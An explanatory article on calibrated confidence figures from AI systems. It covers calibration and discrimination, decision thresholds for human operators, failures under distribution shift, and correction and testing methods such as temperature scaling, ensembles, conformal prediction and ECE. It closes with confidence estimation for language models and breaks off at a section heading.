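# Calibrated confidence from AI systems: what it can tell human operators, and where it fails under distribution shift

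## What a confidence figure tells an operator

Many AI systems indicate how likely their answers are to be right. An image classifier may label a chest scan "pneumonia, 92%", and a language model may write that it is fairly sure. Here, a confidence figure means any such probability, range or grade, and the operator is the person who receives the system's output and decides whether to act on it, check it or reject it. If the figure is sound, the operator can concentrate on the doubtful cases and let the others through. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where researchers in the 1960s were already comparing stated chances of rain with the number of wet days.

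On April 25, 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US defense secretary, held a listening session on AI ethics at Stanford University, according to DVIDS (2019), the US military's media service. Herbert Lin, a Stanford professor, told the board that people trust computers too readily, and suggested that the military require its AI systems to report how confident they are in their conclusions. Lin said a system should sometimes say "I have no idea what I'm doing here, don't trust me", as reported in VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*.

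Lin also submitted a book chapter, included in the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019). Its main example is a classifier trained on pictures of dogs to identify their breed. Given a new picture of a dog, it returns the likeliest breed. Given a picture of a dolphin, it can't be expected to answer "dolphin", since it was trained on no examples of one, but Lin would like it to detect that the picture is outside its competence and alert the user. Both pictures are new to the system, so it has to determine whether an input differs from the training pictures only in detail or is highly dissimilar to them. Lin calls this the hard problem. He cites a 2014 review of novelty detection by Pimentel and colleagues, who found many partial methods but no universally applicable one. Lin concludes that some strange inputs will pass as ordinary ones, and that the user will keep trusting the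 output without knowing that anything has changed.

In war this could be serious. A government may believe that its decision-support software has learned from an adequate range of conflicts, and then meet tactics or weapons that no planner expected. The software will still produce a recommendation. Lin's argument supports the conclusion that nobody should take the lack of a warning from the system as a sign that the case is ordinary. Lin goes further in places and writes that the user has no way to know when a case is novel, but the argument doesn't support this, because a particular detector can work tolerably well in a narrow job even though there is no universal one.

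Another commenter in the same file, Lydia Kostopoulos, asked for a milder measure, an "algorithm confidence" rating on intelligence products to help human decision makers judge how to use them. Such a rating describes how a system performs on ordinary cases. Lin's warning concerns unusual cases, where a system that is otherwise good may fail badly. None of the five principles in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, its recommendations of October 2019, mentions confidence reports. Under the principle headed "reliable", the board instead recommends that each system have an explicit, well-defined domain of use and that testing cover that domain. A dog classifier whose stated domain is photographs of dogs would meet the requirement for a defined domain, but somebody would still have to notice when it was given a photograph of a dolphin.

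### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r for every score r between 0 and 1, where s is the score the system assigns and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs. For a confidence figure, the outcome is that the answer is right. The condition applies only to groups of answers, so a few hundred answers given at 70% can refute that figure, but a single right or wrong answer cannot.

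Discrimination is how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones, and a system can be calibrated without having any. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster ignores the evidence and announces 50% every evening. Another has a crystal ball, announces either 100% or 0%, and is always correct. Both are calibrated, but the first forecaster's figure is just the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to hang out the washing tomorrow.

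Foster and Hart use two such forecasts in *Calibeating* (2022) to explain why calibration is the wrong test for finding an expert. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, on which 0 is perfect. Grouping forecasts by their stated value splits the score into two parts. The calibration part is the squared difference between the stated value and the actual frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts. The refinement part is the actual frequency times one minus that frequency, averaged in the same way, and it is small when each group contains nearly all wet or nearly all dry days. A constant 50% forecast in the alternating climate has a calibration part of about 0 and a refinement part of ½ × ½, so it scores a quarter. The perfect forecast scores 0 on both parts.

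Football betting is a less artificial example. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of matches in Italy's Serie A with the probabilities implied by the betting market. The two had almost the same expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual rates. The model did slightly better on a second measure, a slope that should equal 1 when the probabilities can be taken at face value, with 0.995 against the market's 1.103. The market still forecast better because its probabilities were sharper, meaning they moved further from the average in the right direction. A third set of forecasts, which gave only base rates, was almost perfectly calibrated but could barely distinguish one match from another. An operator who ranked the three by calibration error alone would have learned very little about which to consult.

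### What the figure is for

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit of time, money or whatever else matters by checking an answer, and 10 units by accepting a wrong one. Suppose also that a check always catches an error. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked loses the operator 10 × (1 − p) units on average, while checking it loses 1. Accepting is therefore better only when p is above 90%.

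Suppose a check costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10. An operator accepts an answer stated at 95% confidence without checking it, because the expected cost is 0.5, half the cost of a check. But if answers stated at 95% are right only 60% of the time, each accepted answer costs 4 on average. Over a thousand such answers, the operator expects to lose 500 but loses about 4,000. Checking them all would have cost 1,000, so the operator would have been better off with no confidence figure and a habit of checking everything.

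The operator should accept an answer without checking it when the confidence figure is above one minus the loss from a check divided by the loss from an error. If the loss is 5 for a check and 10 for an error, that threshold is 50%. Lin notes that the military may add AI to a system to make it faster, in which case a human who stops to second-guess it may defeat the purpose. The loss from a check is then large, so the threshold is low and the operator accepts far more answers on the basis of the figure.

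With the same costs, better discrimination can lower the operator's total cost even when accuracy is unchanged. Suppose two calibrated systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first states 80% every time, which is below the threshold, so the operator checks all 1,000 answers at a cost of 1,000. The second states 98% on half of its answers, of which 490 are right, and 62% on the other half, of which 310 are right. The operator accepts the first half, where the ten errors cost 100, and checks the second half at a cost of 500, for a total of 600.

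In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) works through a decision of the same form, whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day brings a loss of 1 and going without on a wet day brings a loss of 3, so carrying one is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25%. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated at each stated value, the total loss a person expects from this rule equals the total they actually incur, and no other threshold does better. The proof requires the forecasts to be calibrated on each set of cases with equal stakes. For umbrellas, calibration over all days is enough, because the stakes barely change from day to day. It may not be enough in a hospital, where an error on an urgent case may do a hundred times as much harm as one on a routine case. A confidence figure of 95% that is accurate over all patients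 together, but not for the urgent ones, will mislead the operator on the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

Perdomo and Recht, quoted by Höltgen, argue that calibration helps people communicate but "doesn't mean much" beyond giving them a shared interpretation. They have a point, because an operator who knows that this system is right 60% of the time when it reports 95% can read the figure as 60% and decide as well as anyone. Höltgen replies that, of two predictors with equal discrimination, the calibrated one guarantees better decisions. That is true for people who take the figure at face value. Most operators have little choice but to do so, because working out the correction requires cases with known answers. The correction also goes out of date when conditions change, usually without warning.

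### A claim about a class of cases

A confidence figure of 95% on one answer is a claim about a class of similar cases rather than about that answer alone, and somebody or something has chosen the class. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem. Dawid gives the example of estimating the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. The usual method is to pick some characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking, find the people in the records who share them with Sam, and take their death rate. Different characteristics give a different rate, although nothing about Sam has changed. Adding more characteristics doesn't solve the problem, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left in it. In Dawid's second example, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other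 exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both choices are reasonable, and the two rates will usually differ.

According to Höltgen, every probability, including one from a machine-learning system, depends on an abstraction, a decision about which features of a situation to keep, and on a method for turning those features into a number. In a trained classifier, the training process determines much of this, and the operator seldom sees which features were kept.

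Suppose a hospital tests a scan-reading system and finds that, of 1,000 answers stated at 95% confidence, 950 were right. Of the 1,000, 900 were for scans from the fixed scanner, and 880 of those were right. The other 100 were for scans from a portable machine used at the bedsides of the sickest patients, and only 70 of those were right. The system is calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but for a doctor on the intensive care ward, who sees only portable scans, answers stated at 95% are right 70% of the time. At the costs given earlier, accepting one of those answers costs 3 on average, while checking it costs 1.

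Hu makes this point more generally, arguing that a person belongs to many groups at once and that a risk score calibrated within some of them may fail in others. The argument responds to the many writers on fairness who hold that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for everybody. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because the cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong form a group in which its figures fail. An operator cannot pick out those cases in advance, so the proof does not make calibration worthless, but it does mean that calling a system "calibrated" is incomplete without specifying the cases. The groups that matter to an operator are those that people can recognise beforehand, like the portable scans.

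Past results support a confidence figure for new cases only as far as those cases resemble the old ones. Höltgen gives a bound for tests on a random sample from the whole population of cases. If a system's stated confidence differs from its real success rate by 20 percentage points on average over that population, no more than about 10% of possible samples of 200 cases would show a gap below 5 points. For samples of 500, the limit is 0.4%. A bad figure will therefore rarely look good in a test on a few hundred held-out cases, which are labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. This holds only if the test cases are sampled from the population the system is used on. If they come from a different population, a larger test only measures that population more precisely.

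Distribution shift is any difference between the cases people used to build and test a system and the cases it handles in use. There are three main kinds, and each can affect an email spam filter.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and right answer does not, as when a filter built on office mail goes to work in a school, where messages are about different things but the same message would still be spam in either place.
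- **Prevalence shift**, also called label shift: the classes become more or less common while each looks the same as before, as when spam grows from a tenth of the mail to half of it.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between input and right answer itself changes, as when a user who used to report a shop's newsletters as junk begins to want them.

Real changes often combine these, and the operator may see no sign of them on the screen, where the filter still reports 95% confidence.

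The dolphin is a more extreme case. It is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data and may have no right answer among the system's options. A classifier that must divide 100% among breeds of dog cannot assign any of it to "not a dog". If it answers "poodle", the chance that it is right is zero, whatever its confidence figure, and no record of its success with dogs could have shown this. Applying Lin's warning therefore requires judging whether the input belongs to the class of cases that the figure describes.

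### The number and the person

An accurate confidence figure does not necessarily help a person make better decisions. A later VentureBeat article returned to Lin's demand and also described an IBM Research experiment in which people predicted a person's annual income with the help of an AI prediction. Showing participants a confidence score raised their trust and brought it more into line with the system's reliability. The researchers had expected decisions to improve as well, but the assisted predictions did not become more accurate.

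That result is not paradoxical, because the checking example assumed an operator who could always find the error, and many operators cannot. If a system states 60% confidence, is right 60% of the time, and prompts its user to substitute a guess that is right half the time, the user ends up with 50 correct answers in every hundred instead of 60, even though the stated confidence was perfectly calibrated. People may also fail to act on what they know. In a 2016 experiment that Lin cites, participants in a simulated emergency followed a robot's directions a few minutes after watching it navigate badly. When it pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave by the safe route they had used to come in. They already had evidence that the robot was unreliable, which is the sort of information a confidence figure is meant to supply.

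A badly calibrated figure can still help if it gives doubtful answers the lowest confidence, because an operator with time to check only twenty cases a day can start with those. Testing whether the figure is right requires cases with known answers, while testing whether it helps requires comparing the decisions people make with and without it.

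## Computing and testing a classifier's confidence

A classifier converts a set of raw scores into a confidence figure, which developers can improve in several ways before testing it. They need separate sets of labelled cases for training the classifier, adjusting its confidence and testing the result. If they test on the cases they used for the adjustment, the confidence will look better calibrated than it is, because they chose the adjustment to fit those cases.

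### From raw scores to a probability

A neural network classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The scores can be any numbers, so the software converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard conversion is the softmax formula, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where z_k is the score for class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network that sorts chest scans gives pneumonia a score of 4, bronchitis 2 and healthy 0. Raising e to those powers gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Dividing each by 63 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the software reports "pneumonia, 87%".

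The formula does not ensure that answers given 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. Any close match comes from training, which adjusts the network to reduce a loss. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, averaged over the training cases. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the true frequencies. But training data are limited, and a large network can get nearly all of its training cases right. Training can then still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in those answers. Raising confidence in one of them from 90% to 99% cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Accuracy on new cases does not rise to match, so the network becomes overconfident.

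*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported poor calibration in the leading networks of the time. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design. In one training run, the error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to have worse calibration, as did networks trained with less regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely).

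This finding does not hold for all newer models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters of older designs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a still newer group was underconfident. Their ConvNeXt model was right on 86.2% of test images but had an ECE of 0.094 because it stated too little confidence. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038.

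Newer networks can still be overconfident, though. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a network over 200 rounds of training. Its ECE was lowest at round 60, and later rounds improved accuracy slightly but made calibration much worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when fine-tuning a language model, Llama3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also reports that miscalibrated models are usually overconfident. Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement, since Hekler's newer models had massive pretraining and strong regularisation. A developer cannot tell from a network's age or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and has to check on held-out cases.

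### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the most widely deployed correction for neural networks, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Developers divide every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax formula. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the method also works for an underconfident network. The classes keep their order, so the system's answers and accuracy do not change.

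To find T, developers run the finished classifier on held-out cases and search for the value that gives the lowest average loss. For example, suppose that 100 held-out scans all received the scores 4, 2 and 0. The top-scoring class was correct for 67 of them, the second for 24 and the third for 9. The average loss is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.85 at T = 3. The search therefore gives a T close to 2, where the classifier's 67% confidence in the top class matches the actual rate. Real cases have varied scores and the same T is applied to all of them, so the match is only approximate.

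The search took about ten steps, or a fraction of a second, and cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible correction, which replaces each score with a weighted mixture of all 100 scores, raised the ECE to 25.5%. That correction has about 10,000 numbers to fit, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit them on.

Platt scaling is older than temperature scaling and was designed for two classes. It converts a single score z into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), and developers fit a and b on held-out cases. The shift b can correct a general lean towards one class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a practical guide to fast classifiers, presents temperature scaling as Platt scaling with b = 0 and still recommends it as the simplest and most effective correction. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for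 machine learning models* (2026), written for systems that read pulse signals from optical sensors, describes the same fitting procedure.

With plenty of held-out data, a more flexible curve can do better than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so higher raw confidence never becomes lower corrected confidence. Hekler's group found that a version that leaves the classifier's answers unchanged beat temperature scaling on every network they tried on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But temperature scaling alone had already removed most of the calibration error, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

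None of these corrections adds information about which answers are doubtful. With two classes, dividing by T cannot change which of two cases has the higher confidence, so discrimination does not change. The corrections are also limited by the held-out labels, because most datasets give each case one label even where experts would disagree. A temperature fitted to single labels may not match the spread of expert opinion. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* studies this mismatch.

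### Asking several networks

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. This shows whether the networks give the same answer, which a single network's confidence can't show. The networks mostly agree on cases like those in the training data. They are more likely to differ on unfamiliar cases, and the average confidence drops when they do.

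In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat ensembles of separately trained networks as the standard for other methods to match, both in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that the ensemble's advantage narrows once each single network is properly calibrated, and they recommend comparing methods using equal amounts of computation.

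Developers should calibrate the ensemble as a whole. Averaging the networks' probabilities usually raises accuracy, but the highest probability in the average can never exceed the average of the networks' own highest probabilities. An ensemble of five calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) distinguishes choosing a separate temperature for each network from choosing a single temperature for all of them together. Only the joint choice accounts for the effect of averaging. Scaling the scores before averaging can also change the ensemble's answer, although temperature scaling never changes the answer of a single network.

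Bayesian methods start from a similar idea. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them, giving each the weight it deserves in light of the data. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it:

- **Monte Carlo dropout** takes one network, switches off a random part of it on each of several runs, and averages the results.
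- **Variational inference** learns a centre and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of values to train.
- **Last-layer Laplace** fits a bell curve around the weights of the final layer, after ordinary training has finished.

These methods usually do worse than ensembles. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg say this is because the methods explore the neighbourhood of one solution, while separately trained networks arrive at different solutions. Attempts to build ensembles with less compute often fail for the same reason. The networks in BatchEnsemble, for example, share most of their weights and behave almost identically, so their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. Some single networks come close to ensemble quality by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data, and they take about as much compute to run as an ordinary network.

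### Noise and lack of data

A confidence of 50% can mean that the scan is too blurred for anyone to read, or that the network was trained on too few scans of that kind. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't help with a blurred scan, for which the doctor needs a better picture.

An ensemble appears to offer a way to separate uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Suppose four networks each give pneumonia a probability of 50%. Their agreement on 50% suggests noise. If two networks instead give 99% and the other two give 1%, the average is still 50%, but their disagreement suggests a lack of data. The usual calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities,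 noise is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and lack of data is the difference. The total is 1 bit in both examples. The calculation attributes all of it to noise in the first example, but in the second it attributes only 0.08 bits to noise and 0.92 to lack of data.

In practice, attempts to separate noise from missing knowledge mostly fail. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that no existing method separated them, and that for an ensemble on ImageNet the two estimates were practically the same quantity. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of two standard ways of splitting uncertainty, including the entropy calculation, worked. According to the position paper *Position* (2025), estimates of noise detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of missing knowledge do, which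 should not happen if they measured different things. The estimates are therefore not reliable enough to justify a display that tells an operator "this scan is ambiguous" instead of "this system lacks experience".

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set, built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it goes like this:

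1. For each held-out case, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The result is near 1 when the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The position is the number of cases plus one, times the target, rounded up if necessary: 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new case, keep every answer for which one minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.

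If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. A scan with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 gets the set "pneumonia", while one with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets "pneumonia or bronchitis".

We can prove this by ranking the new case's result for its right answer, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 old results. If the new case is of the same sort as the old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, ignoring ties. In 90 of those places, the result is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right answer.

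Here, "the same sort of case" means that the 100 cases, including the new one, are exchangeable: shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but a summer scan judged against 99 winter scans may not be. The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes. A useless classifier also reaches 90%, but only by returning large sets. A system could reach any target by listing every possible answer each time, so *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) recommends sets no larger than necessary.

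The guarantee is also only an average over cases. Suppose a system has a 95% target and a rare kind of scan makes up 4% of its cases. The system could miss the right answer on all of those scans and still hit the target by covering 99% of the rest, since 0.96 × 0.99 is about 0.95. No method can guarantee the target rate for every possible input without further assumptions about the data. Given this limit, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies weaker guarantees that are achievable.

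When groups can be recognised in advance, developers can run the procedure separately on each one, with its own held-out cases and threshold. They can also measure how much coverage varies around the average, which *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) regards as essential. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing the coverage for each group and reporting the lowest, and doing the same for each size of set. Checking by size matters because the 90% guarantee covers sets of all sizes taken together, whereas an operator may well assume that the answer in a single-answer set has a 90% chance of being correct.

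The 90% is also an average over all the held-out samples the developers might have drawn. For a single sample of 99 cases, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), and will usually lie between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 held-out cases, about the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

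### Testing the figure

A reliability diagram is the usual first test of a classifier's confidence. Developers sort the test cases into bins by stated confidence and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends the average over the bin's midpoint, which is misleading when cases cluster towards one end. The points lie along the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident. The plain diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may rest on only three cases. Printing the counts and drawing error bars helps.

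Here is a test on 200 cases. The last column gives the range in which a calibrated system's results would fall about 95% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Actual rate | Gap | Range for a calibrated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points | 84–96% |
| 70% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points | 58–82% |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | none | 40–70% |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by share of cases: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

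Some of the gap between confidence and accuracy is due to chance. When a calibrated system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, so the rate can easily be 6 points above or below 90%. The 80% in the first row is well outside that range, which is good evidence of overconfidence. The 5-point gap in the second row is not evidence of miscalibration, because with only 60 cases, chance alone can produce a gap of about 12 points in either direction.

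With a range of 6 points, the test can also miss a real fault. A system that is right 85% of the time when it states 90% would pass about two times in three. The range shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so narrowing it to 2 points takes 900 cases in which the system states 90%. Very high confidence is the hardest to check. A run of 300 right answers is only just enough to rule out an error rate above 1%, and checking a stated confidence of 99.9% takes thousands of cases.

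### What the calibration error hides

Chance deviations add to ECE instead of cancelling out, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. A perfectly calibrated system with the same mix of stated confidence figures would score about 0.04 on average on 200 cases. The measured 0.065 is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, and the first row of the table alone is stronger evidence. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 200 cases, and ECE was consistently large. The bias shrinks as the number of cases grows, so comparing two systems tested on different numbers of cases favours the one tested on more.

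The choice of bins also affects ECE, even for the same system on the same test. If the developers put all 200 cases in one bin, the average confidence is 77% and the actual rate is 73.5%. ECE drops to 0.035 because the underconfident cases cancel part of the overconfidence. If they give every case its own bin, ECE rises to 0.349, because a single answer is either right or wrong, so its accuracy can't match a confidence of, say, 90%.

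For years, ECE was usually computed with 15 bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give less bias. They also showed that a poor measure can lead to the wrong choice of correction method. Choosing between three methods by the usual ECE gave the same result as their best estimate for only three networks out of ten, compared with seven out of ten for an improved version. Some later work has adopted bins with equal numbers of cases. Hekler's group used 15 of them, and Xie's group reported ECE with both kinds of bin.

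*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that, even with the best number of bins, the bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. *V-ECE* (2026) uses no bins. Its estimator relies on a learned correction of the stated confidence, which, for the ordinary average gap, only has to identify whether that confidence is too high or too low. Developers who keep the ordinary ECE can estimate its margin of error by redrawing the test cases at random many times, with repeats, and measuring how much the result varies, or use a formula such as the one in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024), which applies to a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

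ECE has other faults that a larger test does not fix. Lane lists seven, including that a system that states only the base rate gets a perfect score. In a problem with many classes, the standard ECE checks only the top answer, so a doctor can't use it to check whether a 5% chance of cancer is really 5%. Errors for different groups can also cancel out inside a bin, as they did for the fixed and portable scanners in the hospital example. Lane describes a version of the reliability diagram that reveals this cancellation by splitting each bin into two groups of cases, chosen to differ as much as possible in accuracy. It seems to be little used.

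### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Foster and Hart split into a calibration part and a refinement part, avoids bins and takes discrimination into account. On the 200 cases it comes to 0.1915. The refinement part divides further, so that the whole score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty:

- **Reliability** is the calibration part: 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.0058.
- **Resolution** is how far the actual rates in the groups spread around the overall rate of 73.5%, again squared and averaged: 0.0090. Higher is better.
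- **Uncertainty** is the overall rate times one minus that rate: 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.1948. It depends only on how often the system is right.

The refinement term, uncertainty minus resolution, makes up nearly the whole score in this example. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term of 0.0058 and leave 0.186. A system that stated 73.5% confidence for every answer would score 0.195, only slightly worse than the tested system's 0.1915. The main problem is therefore that the system's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure and temperature scaling cannot fix.

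The split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is uninformative when every confidence figure is different, because the resolution and uncertainty parts then cancel and the reliability part equals the whole score. Modern classifiers rarely output exactly the same figure twice, so developers have to go back to bins to get a meaningful split. The total score is valid without bins and is a fair way to compare two systems on the same test cases.

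### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they cost and in what they promise.

| Method | Held-out cases to set it up | Computing cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax | None | None extra | Nothing |
| Temperature scaling | Hundreds to thousands, for one number | A fraction of a second, once | Same answers as before; no fixed level of calibration |
| Platt scaling | Similar, for two numbers | Very small, once | No fixed level of calibration |
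| Isotonic regression | More, since the curve is flexible | Small, once | Higher raw confidence never becomes lower |
| Ensemble of five | None, but some for a joint temperature | Five times the training and running | Nothing formal, though it tests best |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | One training, several runs per case | Nothing formal |
| Conformal prediction | About 1,000 | Very small, once | The right answer is in the set at the chosen rate, on average, for exchangeable cases |

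Developers can combine these methods by using an ensemble to produce the probabilities, a single temperature fitted to the whole ensemble to correct them, and conformal prediction to turn them into sets of labels, provided that the last two steps use different held-out cases. For a team with one trained network and little money, temperature scaling is the obvious first choice because it costs almost nothing and removes most of the average calibration error. An ensemble is worth the extra money where missing a doubtful case has serious consequences, since it can also improve discrimination. The adjustment fits the conditions in which the held-out cases arose, and Hekler and colleagues found that under severe shift it can leave a network worse calibrated than before.

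A shortage of labelled cases often limits this work more than a shortage of computing power. A hospital with 2,000 labelled scans left after training might use 1,000 to adjust the system and 1,000 to test it. If a tenth of the scans come from the portable machine, which is used for the sickest patients, the test contains only 100 portable scans. Even if the system stated 90% confidence on every one, their measured accuracy would be uncertain by 6 percentage points either way. The hospital would do better to label extra portable scans and test them separately than to add another thousand scans from all machines.

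## Getting confidence from language models and agents

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of possible answers, each with a score that developers can turn into a probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The French capital is Paris". Developers therefore have to decide what the confidence figure should measure, and the four common methods measure different things.

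### Four sources for the figure

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model computes one for every token it writes. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product, 0.68, is the chance of producing that exact text. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers usually take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. Both numbers measure how likely a particular wording is, so an answer that could equally well begin in two ways gets a low number even if both are correct, and a common mistake in a standard phrase gets a high one.

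Verbalized confidence is a figure the model writes in its answer, such as "Confidence: 85%". Anyone can ask for it, even from a model available only through a company's interface. But the figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing links it to how often the model is right unless training has linked the two.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers takes more work. Developers ask the model the same question, say, 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers match the one the operator sees. If 14 match, the confidence figure is 70%. Software can compare numerical answers directly, but a second model has to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. The figure measures consistency, which is evidence of correctness only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

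A trained predictor estimates confidence from the model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. Developers collect questions with known answers, record the hidden state for each, and fit a small formula, called a probe, that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. They can also fine-tune the network itself to make this prediction. Either way, they need labelled questions and, usually, access to the model's internals.

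*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all four on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using nine open models that reason at length before answering. The table gives averages over 36 pairings of model and question set. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

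| Source of the figure | What it measures | Extra cost | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the wording was | None | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Verbalized confidence | What the model writes when asked | A second response, in this test | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | How often the model repeats itself | 100 more responses | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Predictor trained on correctness | Internal patterns that went with right answers | Labelled questions | 0.051 | 0.732 |

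Verbalized confidence did worst, even with the best of ten prompts. Agreement separated right from wrong answers far better than the other methods, but few operators can wait or pay for a hundred answers to each question. The trained predictor was the best calibrated, although its training used labelled questions from the same sets as the test, an advantage that a system in use often lacks.

### How post-training damages calibration

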